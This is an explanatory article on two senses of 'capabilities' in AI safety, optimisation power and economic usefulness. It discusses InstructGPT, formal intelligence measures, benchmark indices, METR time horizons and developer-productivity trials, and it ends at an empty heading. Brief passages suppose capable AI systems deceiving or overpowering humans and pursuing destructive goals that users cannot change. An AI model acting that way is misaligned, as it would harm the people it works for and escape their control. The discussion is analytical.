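# Two meanings of "capabilities" in AI safety debates: optimisation power and economic usefulness

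## What "capabilities" refers to and why the word causes disputes

In discussions of AI safety, the "capabilities" of an AI system are the things it can do. The word usually appears beside "alignment", the degree to which a system tries to do what its designers or users intend. People who work on AI safety use both words to classify systems and research projects, but they do not all mean the same thing by "capabilities". Some mean optimisation power, which is how strongly a system can steer outcomes towards a goal, whatever the goal is. Others mean usefulness, which is how much a system helps its users get what they want, after subtracting its costs and errors.

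Optimisation power and economic usefulness often rise together, which makes the difference easy to miss, but a system can have much more of one than the other. A translation program that saves a firm several hours a day is useful, though it has little power to steer outcomes. Few customers would want a brilliant planner that ignored its instructions, even though it would have a great deal of optimisation power.

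### One model, two answers

In January 2022 OpenAI changed the default language models on its API, the interface through which customers' software sends text to a model. The previous default, GPT-3, was a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a request for an explanation, it may explain, or it may list similar requests, since web pages often contain such lists. Users therefore had to write their prompts carefully. OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to follow instructions and named the resulting models InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that they were the new default.

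The method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that people prefer. Hired labellers first wrote examples of good responses to prompts that customers had submitted, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The labellers then compared the models' outputs and marked the ones they preferred. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a "reward model" to predict which output a labeller would favour. OpenAI then adjusted GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

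OpenAI's view was that the procedure did little to raise GPT-3's capabilities. It said the procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out by prompting. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, so it could teach the model only a limited amount. Scores on academic language tests stayed roughly level once OpenAI mixed some of the original training data back in. If "capabilities" means what the model knows, or what a skilled user could get out of it, there are good grounds to agree with OpenAI.

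A customer who took "capabilities" to mean what the product does for the person using it had equally good grounds to say they had increased considerably. A plain request now produced a usable response, and OpenAI's labellers preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

Each answer is correct under a common use of the word, but the "no" needs qualifying. The labellers still preferred InstructGPT when GPT-3 received a prefix that put it into an instruction-following mode, so a simple change of prompt did not close the gap. Academic tests are also a poor measure of optimisation power, because a model that reliably does what it is asked may steer outcomes better than one that doesn't, even if it knows no more. Someone who thinks in terms of optimisation power could therefore defend either answer, depending on whether they count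 what the model can do at its best or what it does when simply asked.

The same question arose on a much larger scale with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. By some estimates it had 100 million users in January, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), John Schulman, who helped build it, said that the models' raw technical capabilities, on standard benchmarks, did not differ substantially, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who also worked on it, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Both men were using "capable" for something that had barely changed while the number of users grew rapidly.

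### Definitions in circulation

Published definitions do not settle the dispute, because they lean towards different meanings. *AI Capabilities*, a short reference page on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about alignment, describes capabilities as the growing abilities of AIs to "act effectively in increasingly complex environments". This definition leans towards optimisation power, since it does not mention customers or whether anyone wants the effective action. The page leaves that question to alignment, which it describes as efforts to ensure that the actions are also intended by the AI's creators and good for humanity. The forum applies the label more loosely than the definition suggests, to posts about game-playing agents but also to posts about what the image generator DALL-E 2 can and cannot draw.

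The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) offers something closer to an official definition, since over 100 experts contributed to it and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Its glossary defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or system can perform, and "how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions". It defines alignment as a propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The emphasis on tasks brings this definition of capabilities closer to usefulness, but only partly, because harmful tasks such as writing malware also count.

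How much GPT-3's capabilities rose in 2022 depends on how one reads the phrase "in specific conditions". They rose if the condition is a plain request from an ordinary user, but much less if it is the best prompt an expert can devise. Bengio and colleagues also hold that capability gains increasingly come from post-training, the stage after the initial training on large amounts of data, which includes RLHF. In their usage, then, further training can raise capabilities. This does not contradict OpenAI's remark about "unlocking", which concerned one light round of training in 2022. Post-training now includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as proofs and computer code, which developers use to make models better at mathematics and programming.

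Researchers infer a model's capabilities from its behaviour. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) explains that they can observe only the outputs a system produces in a particular context, and that they summarise its behaviour across many contexts to form an impression of what it is capable of. Two teams can reach different conclusions about the same model if they differ in elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, tools or light training. A model connected to the internet and given a web browser can also retrieve information and act in ways it could not before. On this account, its capabilities have expanded even though nothing inside the model has changed.

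AI companies also need a definition of capabilities to decide when a model requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a set of internal rules for tracking "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm", including biological and chemical capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out the framework's two thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Neither threshold depends on revenue or customer satisfaction, so this use of the word leans towards optimisation power.

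Some of the harm in question would come from people who use the model to do damage, and to them the model is also useful in the ordinary sense. The same skill can serve paying customers. In August 2026 OpenAI found marked advances in coding and cybersecurity in an upcoming model, Astra, and concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced this, noted that more capable models can strengthen defences as well as enable attacks. The same test results thus supported claims about both the model's danger and its value.

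### "Capabilities" in place of "intelligence"

Some safety researchers chose the word "capabilities" to replace "intelligence", which they say derails public discussion of catastrophic risk. Many listeners connect "intelligence" with consciousness or human-like emotion, and a system needs neither to be dangerous. Others grant that a system has done something impressive but deny that it shows "true" intelligence, which shifts the conversation from what the system can do to whether it understands. "Intelligence" also brings mathematics to mind more readily than politics, although skill at persuading and deceiving people may matter more for whether a system could overpower them. The word has associations with harmful ideologies as well.

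These researchers think both steps in the case for catastrophic risk are easier to discuss in terms of capabilities. The first step is that developers are on course to build AI systems with broad abilities within a few decades. People can examine that claim by looking at what successive models do, without first agreeing on what intelligence is. The second step is that such systems would probably outcompete or overpower humans. The supporting example is that humans came to dominate other animals through general abilities such as language and technology, whatever particular mental skills those animals may have had. The researchers still consider "intelligence" a reasonable word for someone studying whether a machine has real understanding.

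The replacement term "capabilities" can sound like a list of separate features that a developer picks from, so a newcomer may reasonably ask why anyone would build a system that is good at deception. The usual reply is that the features tend to arrive together, because training that makes a language model helpful and good at modelling the world also supplies much of what deception requires. Some people in the debate therefore prefer to vary the vocabulary and sometimes say "cognitive ability", which hints at a common cause. They also point out that the strength of a robot's arm is a capability, but not one that worries them.

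The change of word also leaves unclear how much power a capable system has. *Alignment and capabilities*, a forum answer written when GPT-4 was current, argues that no deployed AI threatened human survival because none was capable enough. Its example is AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go far better than any person but does not know that it runs on a computer, or that people could switch the computer off in the middle of a game. "Capable" here means able to endanger humanity, and by that standard a superhuman chess player scores very low, even though a chess club looking for a training partner would rate it highly.

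*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more general argument. It accepts that an AI could seek power, but argues that AI systems are getting smarter through training on particular economically valuable tasks, such as coding, and that this kind of skill is only weakly tied to power. In the real world, according to the post, power depends more on having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Donald Trump, on this view, does not owe his power to being the best optimiser on Earth. The argument usefully corrects intuitions from strategy games, where clever planning is nearly all that counts. It is weaker as a forecast, since people may give a system authority precisely because it does valuable work well.

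### A property of systems and a label for research

People also apply the word "capabilities" to work rather than systems, as when they contrast "capabilities research" with safety research, which aims to reduce the harm that AI systems might cause. Alignment research is the part of safety research that aims to make systems try to do what people intend. The shift from describing a system to labelling a project causes a good deal of the confusion. Even the LessWrong entry treats capabilities as abilities of AIs and alignment as a kind of effort by people, without remarking on the difference.

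A system can be highly capable and badly aligned, and one can at least try to measure each property. A research project is harder to assess in this way because its effects depend on who uses the results and for what, which may become clear only years later. RLHF, for example, made models both more obedient and better at carrying out a task coherently. A great deal of machine learning work is neither capabilities nor alignment research, because it improves performance in one narrow area and is unlikely to spread further. Counting every engineer at a company that builds AI products as a capabilities researcher therefore gives a misleading picture of the field.

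Whether work counts as capabilities research also depends on what "capabilities" means. If the word covers anything that makes an AI more useful or desirable to a person or company, then alignment research is by definition a branch of capabilities research, because customers want systems that do what they ask. It would be a small branch, since faster chips and better training algorithms also make AI more useful but don't by themselves align a system's goals with those of its designers.

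That last point holds if alignment is defined by what a system *tries* to do. A weak chess program and a strong one both try to win, so they differ in capability and not in alignment. If alignment instead means that a system does what its user intends, then a chess program that wins more often is better aligned, because its user intends it to win, and faster chips improve alignment.

A capability externality is an increase in capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. The term comes from economics, where an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders. Researchers disagree about whether safety work should avoid capability externalities, and a project may have a large one in the sense of usefulness but a small one in the sense of optimisation power. Researchers choose projects and decide what to publish partly by whether the work "advances capabilities", so two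 people who use the word differently can reach opposite decisions about the same technique even if they agree on all the facts.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, has already produced disputes of this sort. *Deconfusing capabilities vs alignment*, a LessWrong post, responds to the worry that such research might speed up capabilities more than alignment. It asks "What are capabilities?" and tries splitting the question into whether a technique helps people improve existing kinds of model and whether it could lead to a new kind. It tentatively argues that most interpretability research is poorly suited to routine improvements, because that work moves through trial and error too fast for current tools. Tools for visualising training are a counterexample, since they often make trial and error faster. One commenter wanted researchers to withhold interpretability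 findings by default and publish only after weighing the consequences. Another was more concerned that people outside the laboratory who see promise in a result put money into products, and competitors then have to keep up.

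## Capabilities as optimisation power: definitions and measures

The idea that a capable system steers outcomes strongly predates today's language models, and several writers have tried to make it precise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a measure in a blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He started from the idea that a powerful agent gets results it ranks highly, even when such results are rare among all possible outcomes.

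### Steering measured in bits

The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a way of counting them. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm:

optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high ÷ all possible outcomes)

The fraction is the chance that a random pick would turn out at least as well. Each extra bit means the system hit a target half the size. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million, as Yudkowsky noted in an earlier post, *Optimization*.

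Suppose a manager asks a planning system to arrange the staff's week, and 1,024 schedules are possible. The system has its own ranking of them, perhaps because its developers trained it to keep overtime low, and it chooses the schedule it ranks 4th. Only 4 of the 1,024 schedules, or 1 in 256, rank at least that high, so the system has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. It would have exerted the maximum, 10 bits, if it had chosen the schedule it ranked first.

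The manager cares more about having experienced staff at busy times and ranks the same schedule 700th. This means 700 of the 1,024 schedules are at least as good, so the result scores about 0.55 bits. A schedule chosen at random would score about 1.44 bits on average and would usually suit the manager better.

Both figures are correct, because the formula works with any ranking. The 8 bits measure how strongly the system steered towards its own goal. The 0.55 bits measure how well the result suited the manager, before subtracting drawbacks such as the time spent checking it. Usefulness therefore depends on the user's ranking, while optimisation power can be high on a ranking that no user shares. A stronger planner with the same goal might gain 2 bits by finding the schedule that ranks highest on that goal, but the manager could rank that schedule anywhere.

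Like the researchers who prefer "capabilities" to "intelligence", Yudkowsky wanted to avoid arguments about whether machines are "really" intelligent. In *Optimization* he points out that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future could not do much harm or much good. He also warns that powerful optimisers can have different preferences, so many bits of optimisation power are no evidence of good intentions.

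### What the number of bits depends on

The result depends on which outcomes are counted as possible, even when the system does exactly the same thing. Suppose that 960 of the 1,024 schedules require somebody to be in two places at once, and that the four schedules the system ranks highest do not. If the manager counts only the 64 workable schedules, the 4th best is worth 4 bits rather than 8.

Yudkowsky's formula compares the outcome with a baseline, the probabilities that would hold if nothing were optimising. People tend to use a more demanding baseline and give no credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could hardly find them. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason why many people said that AI had made no progress. The baseline is easy to state for a small puzzle but much harder to state for a company's next ten years, so two careful people could come up with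 very different numbers of bits for the company.

The ranking is also uncertain when the system cannot report it. After thirty coin flips, anyone could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly the resulting string of heads and tails and exerted 30 bits of optimisation to get it. A reader of *Optimization* objected that, with enough freedom in choosing preferences, one can explain any behaviour as optimisation. Yudkowsky proposed using some of the evidence to infer the preferences and the power, then checking whether these predict the rest. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, passes this test easily because predicting that it will win is much simpler than predicting its moves. A base model is a harder case because its apparent goals change with the prompt.

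Another reader objected to treating the bits as evidence that an optimiser is at work. If every known optimiser exerts at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is sound, but the bits still measure how small a target the system hit.

The measure also doesn't account for how hard the search was. Climbing the only hill in a landscape is easier than finding the highest of many hills, yet both can score the same number of bits. When a reader made this point, Yudkowsky replied that it concerns effort, which depends on how a particular mind searches, and that chess might be trivial for a much more advanced mind. A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* found the distinction useful because how a search works matters a great deal to someone comparing search methods,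 but need not matter to people who live among powerful minds and see the results.

Wealth raises a similar problem, because rich people can also bring about unlikely outcomes they want. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits. For optimisation power, though, it seems right to count such resources, because a system with a bank account and administrator passwords can steer outcomes more than an identical system without them.

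### Dividing by resources, and Bostrom's different meaning

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds two conditions to optimisation power. The "cross-domain" condition excludes narrow specialists such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, whereas a human can learn to build both. Efficiency is optimisation power divided by the resources used. In LessWrong's summary of his follow-up post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, the divisor can also be the amount of earlier optimisation that went into making the system. By this standard, biological evolution is stupid compared with human engineers because it needed millions of species and billions of years, even though engineers cannot yet build a butterfly.

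If a measure of optimisation power ignores resources, the best method is usually to try everything, as a commenter on *Optimization* observed. A program that checks all 1,024 schedules scores the full 10 bits without any cleverness. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant replied that the original measure already accounts for resource use, since an AI that spends all its time calculating never achieves anything and scores zero. That reply works for large problems with a deadline, but not for 1,024 schedules, which a computer can check almost instantly.

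Dividing by resources requires a total, but it is unclear how to add hours, electricity and memory, which have no common unit. An economist would normally use a production function, which relates output to each input separately and shows how much one more unit of an input would add. According to a comment on Yudkowsky's next post, *Economic definition of intelligence*, something is a resource only if the agent could have used it for something else it wanted. The denominator then depends on the agent's goal.

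Efficiency and power can also rank systems differently. If a supercomputer reasons like a nine-year-old and a phone reasons like an eight-year-old using a thousandth of the hardware, the phone is more efficient but the supercomputer can do more. A customer paying for the hardware has good reason to care about efficiency, while someone worried about what a system could do to the world would usually want to know its power.

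In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "optimization power" in another sense, to mean the design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. In his account, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals this effort divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard the system is to improve. A thousand engineers working on a weak chess program supply a lot of optimisation power in Bostrom's sense, but the program has very little in Yudkowsky's. The two quantities become linked when a system works on its own successor, because its ability to steer outcomes then contributes to the design effort.

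### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter average an agent's performance over many goals instead of fixing one. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) call this the "optimization power" concept of intelligence.

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The agent always tries to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns reward, so the same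 agent can face any number of different goals.

The agent's score is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, described as a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
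- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 only in the complex environment adds about 0.001 to its score. A generalist that earns half the reward only in the simple environment adds 0.0625, which is 64 times as much.

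This is why Deep Blue scores very low. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, usually repeats the best one and sometimes acts at random. Chess players may find Deep Blue useful despite its low score, as with AlphaZero. An agent with a high score may also fail to be useful. It is good at collecting whatever reward the environment offers, but someone still has to make that reward match what users want.

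Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An intelligent agent should do well in environments where preferring the simplest hypothesis works.

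They accept that the habit sometimes fails. In another of their examples, a questioner offers twenty $10 notes one at a time and hands each over if the player says "yes". After twelve notes, a sensible player says "yes" again, and the questioner shoots him. A dim player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said "no" and survived. A choice counts towards universal intelligence if it is likely to succeed given what the agent knows. Yudkowsky's basic formula measures only the outcome, so the lucky player would score higher, although Yudkowsky also suggests rating plans by their expected results when enough information is available.

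The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but reject giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious reason to think that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. They also think people disagree about what counts as simple. They accept the much weaker claim that simplicity can matter when comparing how much computation different algorithms need.

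*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the weights make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could therefore do very badly in nearly all complex environments and still score well.

Complexity also depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But a 20-bit difference in K can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine.

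Hutter himself later helped prove a more damaging result. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that for any rule of behaviour a computer can follow, such as "always press left", the weights can be chosen so that the rule scores close to the maximum. They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule and gives no further reward once the agent breaks it, then weight this environment far more heavily than the others. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the original weights, can then score close to the minimum.

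A natural choice of reference machine would rule out such contrived weights, but Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found one, and conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions a more modest repair, which is to choose symmetric weights so that an agent acting at random always scores 1/2. That fixes one point on the scale but does not determine how other agents compare.

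Nobody can compute either measure for a real model. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and can only be approximated. Yudkowsky concedes that his own measure cannot be calculated exactly for most real problems, and calls the concept a "gold standard" for judging practical methods. For a deployed language model, one would need a list of every outcome the model might bring about, the probability of each without the model, and the model's ranking of them.

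### The Epoch Capabilities Index

People who track real models therefore rely on test scores. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a correct answer is worth 2 bits compared with random guessing, so here a test score and Yudkowsky's measure are closely related. This connection doesn't hold for a task such as writing a program, because nobody can sensibly list all the programs a model might have written. Researchers usually compare models with one another instead.

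The research organisation Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each of about 200 models. Most models have taken only a minority of the tests, so a plain average would be misleading. Epoch instead assumes that every score follows the same equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 88% when it is 2 units above, and 27% when it is 1 unit below. Epoch estimates C, D and α by finding the values that best fit the scores. Modern IQ tests use a similar method.

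The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions. Epoch first scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the scale.

A high value means that a model tends to do well on many tests. This is close to what the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks calls general capabilities, which are broad abilities that raise performance on many tasks. A high value is only indirect evidence of optimisation power, because benchmark writers decide what counts as a good answer. The index therefore cannot measure how strongly a model would pursue a goal that its testers did not set.

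### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, uses the length of tasks instead. It records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve much like Epoch's:

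chance of success = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and α is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference is zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6.

Time horizons come somewhat closer to measuring steering, since a long task usually requires a model to plan, notice mistakes and keep going. But the tasks are still fairly tidy, and METR has repeatedly warned that performance on them does not carry over directly to other work.

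### Why the scales support rankings but not distances

People read graphs of both measures as showing how fast AI is improving, but the graphs look very different. Epoch's index rises in roughly a straight line, while time horizons curve steeply upwards. A 2026 critique argues that neither scale can show the size of an improvement, because neither has meaningful intervals. On the Celsius scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Test scores do not work like this. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better.

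Epoch's distances between models come largely from the S-shaped curve it chose. Other curves would fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Epoch also has to assume that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. Using only benchmarks that separate models equally sharply would give real intervals, but those intervals would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which may rise faster or slower than the ability people care about.

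Time horizons seem better placed because minutes have a true zero and equal units, but minutes of human work may not be proportional to ability. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, a gain of 426. If ability were proportional to minutes, that gain would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Described as about 1.3 doublings, the same step sounds much smaller. The data alone cannot show which description is right.

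How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers completed tasks from the maintenance of its code about ten times faster than the people it had recruited to be timed. A "two-hour task" might therefore take an expert twelve minutes.

The critique also questions whether progress sped up in 2024, as the two measures seemed to confirm independently. Around that time, benchmark designers introduced many new tests of reasoning, which separate models more sharply than the older tests do. METR's longer tasks probably also separate models more sharply than its shortest ones. Steady progress could then look like acceleration on both graphs as models moved on to the harder material. The critique calls its evidence far from conclusive, so the acceleration may still be real, but the agreement between the two measures supports it less strongly than it appears to.

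Most of this does not change the order of the models. If one model outscores another across a wide range of tests, it is probably better at that kind of work, whichever curve one fits. In marginal cases, though, a model can pass more tasks and get a lower score. If one alters METR's data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it had failed, its time horizon falls by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The order also depends on the mix of tests, since adding hard coding problems favours models that are good at coding.

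If scores rise across a broad set of tests, a reliable order is enough to support the claim that a new training method made a model more capable, but not to show whether it advanced capabilities "a little" or "a lot". People who weigh a project's safety benefits against its capability externalities need some idea of how large the advance was, and neither scale can provide that without further assumptions.

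## Capabilities as usefulness: definitions and evidence from real work

In the usefulness sense, a system's "capabilities" are measured by how much it helps people with their work. The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Its definition covers only work that somebody would pay for, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure covers every environment that a computer can describe.

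The charter does not define "outperform", so it is unclear whether a system outperforms a lawyer if it writes better contracts but costs ten times as much. The list of economically valuable tasks also changes over time. Firms once employed many people to do arithmetic by hand, for example, but nobody would pay for that now.

The words "highly autonomous" bring the definition closer to optimisation power, since a system that works alone has to plan and correct its own mistakes. They also exclude many useful systems. Software that made every accountant twice as fast would be very valuable, but it would not count as AGI if the accountants still had to direct it.

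### Comparing what people can do with a system

One proposal from AI safety forums defines a system's "effectiveness" by what a person can do with it. System X is at least as effective as system Y if a person with X can do everything the same person could do with Y, in the same time or less. X is strictly more effective if the person can also do at least one thing faster. The definition was meant to identify what a safe AI system must match to compete with an unsafe one. Customers choose a system for what they can get done with it, so a safe system has to compete on effectiveness, not just intelligence.

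Suppose a translator needs 20 minutes for a contract and 10 minutes for a menu with system X, but 30 and 15 minutes with system Y. X is more effective. If an update to Y cuts the menu to 5 minutes, neither system is at least as effective as the other, even if the translator earns nearly all her money from contracts. The definition gives only a partial order, meaning it ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. Most serious competitors have different strengths, so many of the most interesting pairs would be unranked. A full ranking would require weighting the tasks, for example by what clients pay, and other weights could reverse the result.

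Effectiveness also depends on the user's skills and on what else is available. In 2012 a person with AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, could sort far more pictures than a person without it. Free tools now do the job better, so AlexNet no longer gives anyone an advantage. The proposal is therefore to fix a year and ask what a person could do with the system and the other technology of that year. Systems should be compared with today's alternatives when predicting which ones customers will adopt. A fixed year is better for judging danger, because a harmful system remains harmful even when everyone owns a similar one.

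If the system does all the work, its effectiveness depends on how well it achieves goals and how well the user can convey a goal to it. A system can therefore be ineffective and still dangerous if it is good at pursuing a destructive goal that no user can change. When a person does some of the steps, as people usually do, the result also depends on how long those steps take and how serious the consequences of mistakes are.

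### A simple model of net value

The effect of those costs is easy to see in a small model. It is only an illustration, and the figures are invented. Suppose a firm gives a system many similar tasks:

net value per task = pV − (1 − p)L − c − k

- p is the success rate, the share of tasks that the system does correctly.
- V is what a success is worth to the firm.
- L is what the firm loses from a failure.
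- c is the cost of running the system.
- k is the cost of having a person supervise it.

Suppose V is $100, L is $400, c is $5 and k is $10. A failure costs more than a success earns, as might happen when a wrong payment takes days to sort out. At a success rate of 80%, the firm averages $80 per task in gains from successes, $80 in losses from failures and $15 in costs, so it loses $15 per task. At 95%, it gains $95, loses $20 and pays $15, which leaves $60. It breaks even at a success rate p of 83%, where 100p − 400(1 − p) = 15.

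Changes to the other terms can have a similar effect:

| What changes | Success rate | Loss from a failure | Running cost | Supervision | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | $400 | $5 | $10 | −$15 |
| The system fails less often | 95% | $400 | $5 | $10 | $60 |
| The system is cheaper to run | 80% | $400 | $1 | $10 | −$11 |
| Automatic checks stop three in four failures before they do damage | 80% | $100 | $5 | $10 | $45 |

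In every row, the system does equally good work when it succeeds, so the best it can do stays the same. The lower running cost barely helps because failures make up most of the total cost, but for small tasks it can determine whether the system is worth using. If labelling an email correctly is worth 4 cents, a wrong label costs 1 cent and nobody checks, then a system with an 80% success rate earns 3 cents per email before running costs. It loses money if processing an email costs 5 cents and makes money if it costs 1 cent.

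METR's 50% time horizon is therefore a poor guide to when a firm can hand work to a model. On tasks of that length a model fails half the time, and the firm in the example would lose $165 per task. Even a positive net value may not justify using a model. If an employee can do the task for a net gain of $70, the firm has no reason to use a model that nets $60.

Reliability adds to optimisation power as well as usefulness. Suppose a plan needs ten such tasks in a row and failures are independent. A system with an 80% success rate finishes about 11% of these plans, and one with a 95% success rate finishes about 60%. The second system is much better at steering events to a distant goal, so it also has more optimisation power. The two senses are easiest to tell apart when the tasks are short, or when only the price or the ease of checking changes.

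### What AI tools did to developers' working time

Programming gives the best evidence on real work, because developers adopted AI early and their software records what they do. In one well-known trial, AI slowed its users down even though it could write much of the code. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR studied 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Those who used AI mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

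Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%. Users' impressions are therefore weak evidence of usefulness, even when the users have just done the work.

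Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. In terms of the model above, supervising the AI took more time than its help saved.

In preliminary tests on several of the same projects, AI agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help often got the core of a solution right, but they left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Maintainers of projects with strict standards will not accept such work until somebody fixes these problems.

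Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. The developers in their trial knew the code very well, which left the AI little to add, and the projects were unusually large and mature. AI might save a lot of time on a new project or in unfamiliar code. The trial also measured only time, and some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which benefits them even if the task takes longer.

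The tools have improved greatly since then, but measuring their effect has become harder. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had been in the original trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so the results are consistent with AI having no effect on task time in either group.

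METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, although lower pay probably also put some off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This reluctance is some evidence that AI is useful, but it cannot show how much time AI saves, since the developers in the first trial also liked a tool that slowed them down.

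### More code, but less extra software

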